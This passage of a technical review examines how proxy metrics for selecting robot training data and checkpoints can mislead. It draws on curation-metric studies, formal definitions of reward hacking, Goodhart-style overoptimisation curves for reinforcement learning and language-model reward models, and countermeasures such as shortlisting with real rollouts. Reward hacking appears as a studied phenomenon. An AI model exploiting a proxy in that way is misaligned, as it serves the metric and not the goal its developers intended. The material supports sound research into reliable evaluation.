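Developers also use proxies to select training data. They score each demonstration with a curation metric and discard the low-scoring ones before training. Researchers often judge these metrics by how well they detect defective demonstrations, which makes detection a proxy for improving the policy. The usual measure of detection is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen clean demonstration scores higher than a randomly chosen defective one, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

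In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) tested seven metrics on a simple simulated task of picking up an object and carrying it to a goal. In 40% of the demonstrations, the gripper opened too early and dropped the object. Policies succeeded 36.0% of the time when trained on the unfiltered data and 62.7% when trained only on clean data. Filtering with a nearest-neighbour metric, which had an AUROC of 0.86, raised success to 48.0%. Filtering with a metric that compares each demonstration's path with the rest of the data, which had an AUROC of 0.76, raised it to only 37.3%.

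Across all seven metrics, AUROC and success have a rank correlation of +0.86 in the published figures, so detection was a fairly good guide to success in this experiment. Bedi emphasises, however, that good detection doesn't guarantee a better policy.

Bedi's *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) gave a very different result. It used a more realistic simulation of a robot placing a bowl on a plate, with the same kind of defect in 64 of 80 demonstrations. Each metric was used to select the 60 highest-scoring demonstrations. Success rates are averaged over three training seeds, with 30 rollouts each.

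| Curation metric | AUROC | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper timing | 0.80 | 13.3% |
| Smoothness and gripper timing combined | 0.76 | 91.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.71 | 58.9% |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.64 | 90.0% |
| Smoothness | 0.45 | 63.3% |
| Isolation forest (an outlier detector) | 0.44 | 3.3% |
| Low variation in actions | 0.28 | 77.8% |

Success was 3.3% without filtering and 93.3% with only the 16 clean demonstrations. The best detector produced almost the worst policy. The paper's abstract calls it the worst, but the isolation forest's policy did worse. Bedi reports a rank correlation of -0.14 between detection and success, while the published table gives +0.07. Neither is distinguishable from zero with seven metrics.

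Bedi's explanation is that the gripper-timing metric gave high scores to defective demonstrations in which the gripper opened relatively late, and low scores to some clean ones. A developer who keeps a fixed share of the data needs the metric to separate clean demonstrations from defective ones at the cut-off, but AUROC averages that separation over the whole ranking.

The filter also removed far too few demonstrations for the amount of bad data. Only 16 demonstrations were clean, so at least 44 of the 60 that remained were defective, whichever metric Bedi used. Even perfect detection would only have raised the clean share from 20% to 27%. Success rose from 3.3% to 90% after such a small change, which suggests that the result depends on which defective demonstrations remain, and perhaps on a tipping point in training. With nearest neighbours, success had a standard deviation of 41.7 points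 across the three seeds. The trajectory-alignment metric also used clean demonstrations as its reference, which a developer may not have.

Bedi found that demonstration length is another confounder that can inflate a correlation. Defective demonstrations ran to the 500-step limit, while successful ones ended after about 325 steps, so several metrics reached a perfect AUROC of 1.00 by, in effect, measuring length. After Bedi cut every demonstration to 324 steps, the isolation forest's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.44.

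A third study, Bedi's *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026), tried choosing a different metric for each phase of the task. Bedi trained policies with each candidate metric and kept the one that gave the highest success. The defect occurred only while the robot was lifting the object, so there was nothing to detect in the other three phases, and the choices there mostly reflected noise. Across three tasks, the combined method was never the best of the three strategies and was the worst on two tasks. The exact order is uncertain because success varied so much between the five seeds, but the study shows how selecting on real task success can also go wrong when there is little signal.

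### What the formal results assume

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy can never mislead. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total under the proxy. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

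In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that if a set of policies contains every small variation on some policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies in the set exactly as the true reward does or score them all equally. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions increase in different directions, some small change to the policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, which makes the proxy hackable.

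Earlier work proved that for a finite set of policies, some useful but imperfect unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Even when such a proxy exists, the one a developer is using may still be hackable. For a fixed list of checkpoints, unhackable means that the proxy misorders no pair, which, ties aside, is the same as an MMRV of 0.

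The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend on the states the policy visits. Held-out action error doesn't meet the second assumption, because it depends on the states the demonstrator visited. Measuring success in a simulator uses the right reward but the wrong dynamics. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers this case and proves that an imperfect simulator will rank some policies in the wrong order in almost any large set, and that the existence guarantee for finite sets doesn't hold in this case.

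Hackability means only that optimising a proxy can lead to a bad choice of policy. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in small simulated worlds, such as grids and randomly generated environments. They trained policies on proxies at varying distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

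Karwowski and colleagues use geometry to explain why optimising a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The possible visit counts form a many-sided solid, and optimisation moves through it in the direction that most improves the proxy. If that direction is within 90 degrees of the true reward's, both rewards rise at first. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The researchers derive a stopping rule that prevents any fall if the developer knows an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

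Gao and colleagues measured similar curves for language models in 2022. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller reward models learned from its labels and served as proxies. For best-of-$n$, the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}, \qquad \text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

where KL measures how far selection moves the answers away from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. True reward peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and then declines. They chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$. Reward models trained on more data gave better results and suffered less from overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning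 also describes methods that train no separate reward model.

Later work relates the safe amount of optimisation to the evidence behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, a reward learned from $M$ comparisons can improve true reward by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\text{KL},\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

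where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a certain point, more selection can't raise this limit without more comparisons. Curves of this shape fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons. They liken the whole process to choosing among normal draws with noisy feedback, which is essentially the best-of-100 calculation.

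### A few dozen checkpoints

Most of these results involve much stronger optimisation than choosing a checkpoint does. By the formula above, picking the best of 30 candidates gives a KL of 2.4, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10. The comparison is loose because Gao and colleagues selected answers from one model, while a robot developer selects whole policies.

Training a policy against a proxy can create new faults, while choosing among finished checkpoints can only select faults that some checkpoint already has. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a related result, that for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, best-of-$n$ avoids the severe failures that training can produce. The same reasoning suggests that a learned simulator is safer for comparing a few existing policies than for training a new one.

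The number of candidates matters less when a design choice directly improves the proxy score. A longer history tends to lower action error whether or not the robot does better, so a developer comparing just three history lengths could pick the worst. Planners that read the car's own speed gained a similar advantage on nuScenes. Every policy with such a design has this fault, so it can appear even in a small sample that would probably miss a rare one.

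A lab may also use the same score over several months to choose an architecture, a data filter, a learning rate and a checkpoint, starting each round from the previous winner. The final policy then comes from a much longer search than the last list of ten checkpoints suggests. But for a single choice among similar checkpoints, noise and a proxy that was never valid seem more likely problems than the collapses in the formal results.

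### Countermeasures and their costs

The most reliable remedy is to use the proxy only to draw up a shortlist and then test the shortlisted policies on the robot. In the best-of-100 example, suppose a developer shortlists the five policies with the highest proxy scores and rollouts identify the best of them without error. Its expected quality is about 2.3, compared with 1.77 for the policy with the highest proxy score and 2.51 for the best of all 100. Running each of the five policies 50 times would take about three and a half hours at 50 seconds per rollout.

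The rollouts then become a selection score themselves, so luck inflates the winner's measured success rate. A developer who needs to know that rate, and not just which policy to keep, has to run the winner again. Testing a few policies from outside the shortlist is also worthwhile, because otherwise nobody will discover that the proxy is rejecting good ones. This does use some robot time on policies that will probably fail. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a similar audit for language models, checking a sample of answers with known true scores to see when best-of-$n$ has over-optimized its proxy.

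Averaging two proxies with independent noise raises the expected quality in the best-of-100 example from 1.77 to 2.05. Requiring a good score on both works better against rare large faults. If each proxy independently misscores 1% of policies, both will be wrong on only one policy in 10,000. Two versions of action error computed on the same demonstrations give little of this protection because they share most of their faults, while action error and a simulator probably share fewer. In Bedi's bowl task, smoothness and gripper timing gave success rates of 63.3% and 13.3% separately but 91.1% together, though from only three seeds. Using two proxies takes more computation, and requiring a good score on both will reject some good policies, such as one that does the task differently from the operator and so has a high action error.

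A developer can also fix the selection rule before seeing any scores, specifying the proxy, the checkpoints to compare, the number of finalists and the number of rollouts. This prevents the developer from trying several proxies and keeping the one that favours a preferred policy. Limiting the number of candidates also reduces the chance that one of them has a rare fault. A simple rule, such as always keeping the last checkpoint, can sacrifice some performance, as it did in robomimic's tests. Fixing the rule also doesn't make an invalid proxy valid, such as validation loss on those same tasks.
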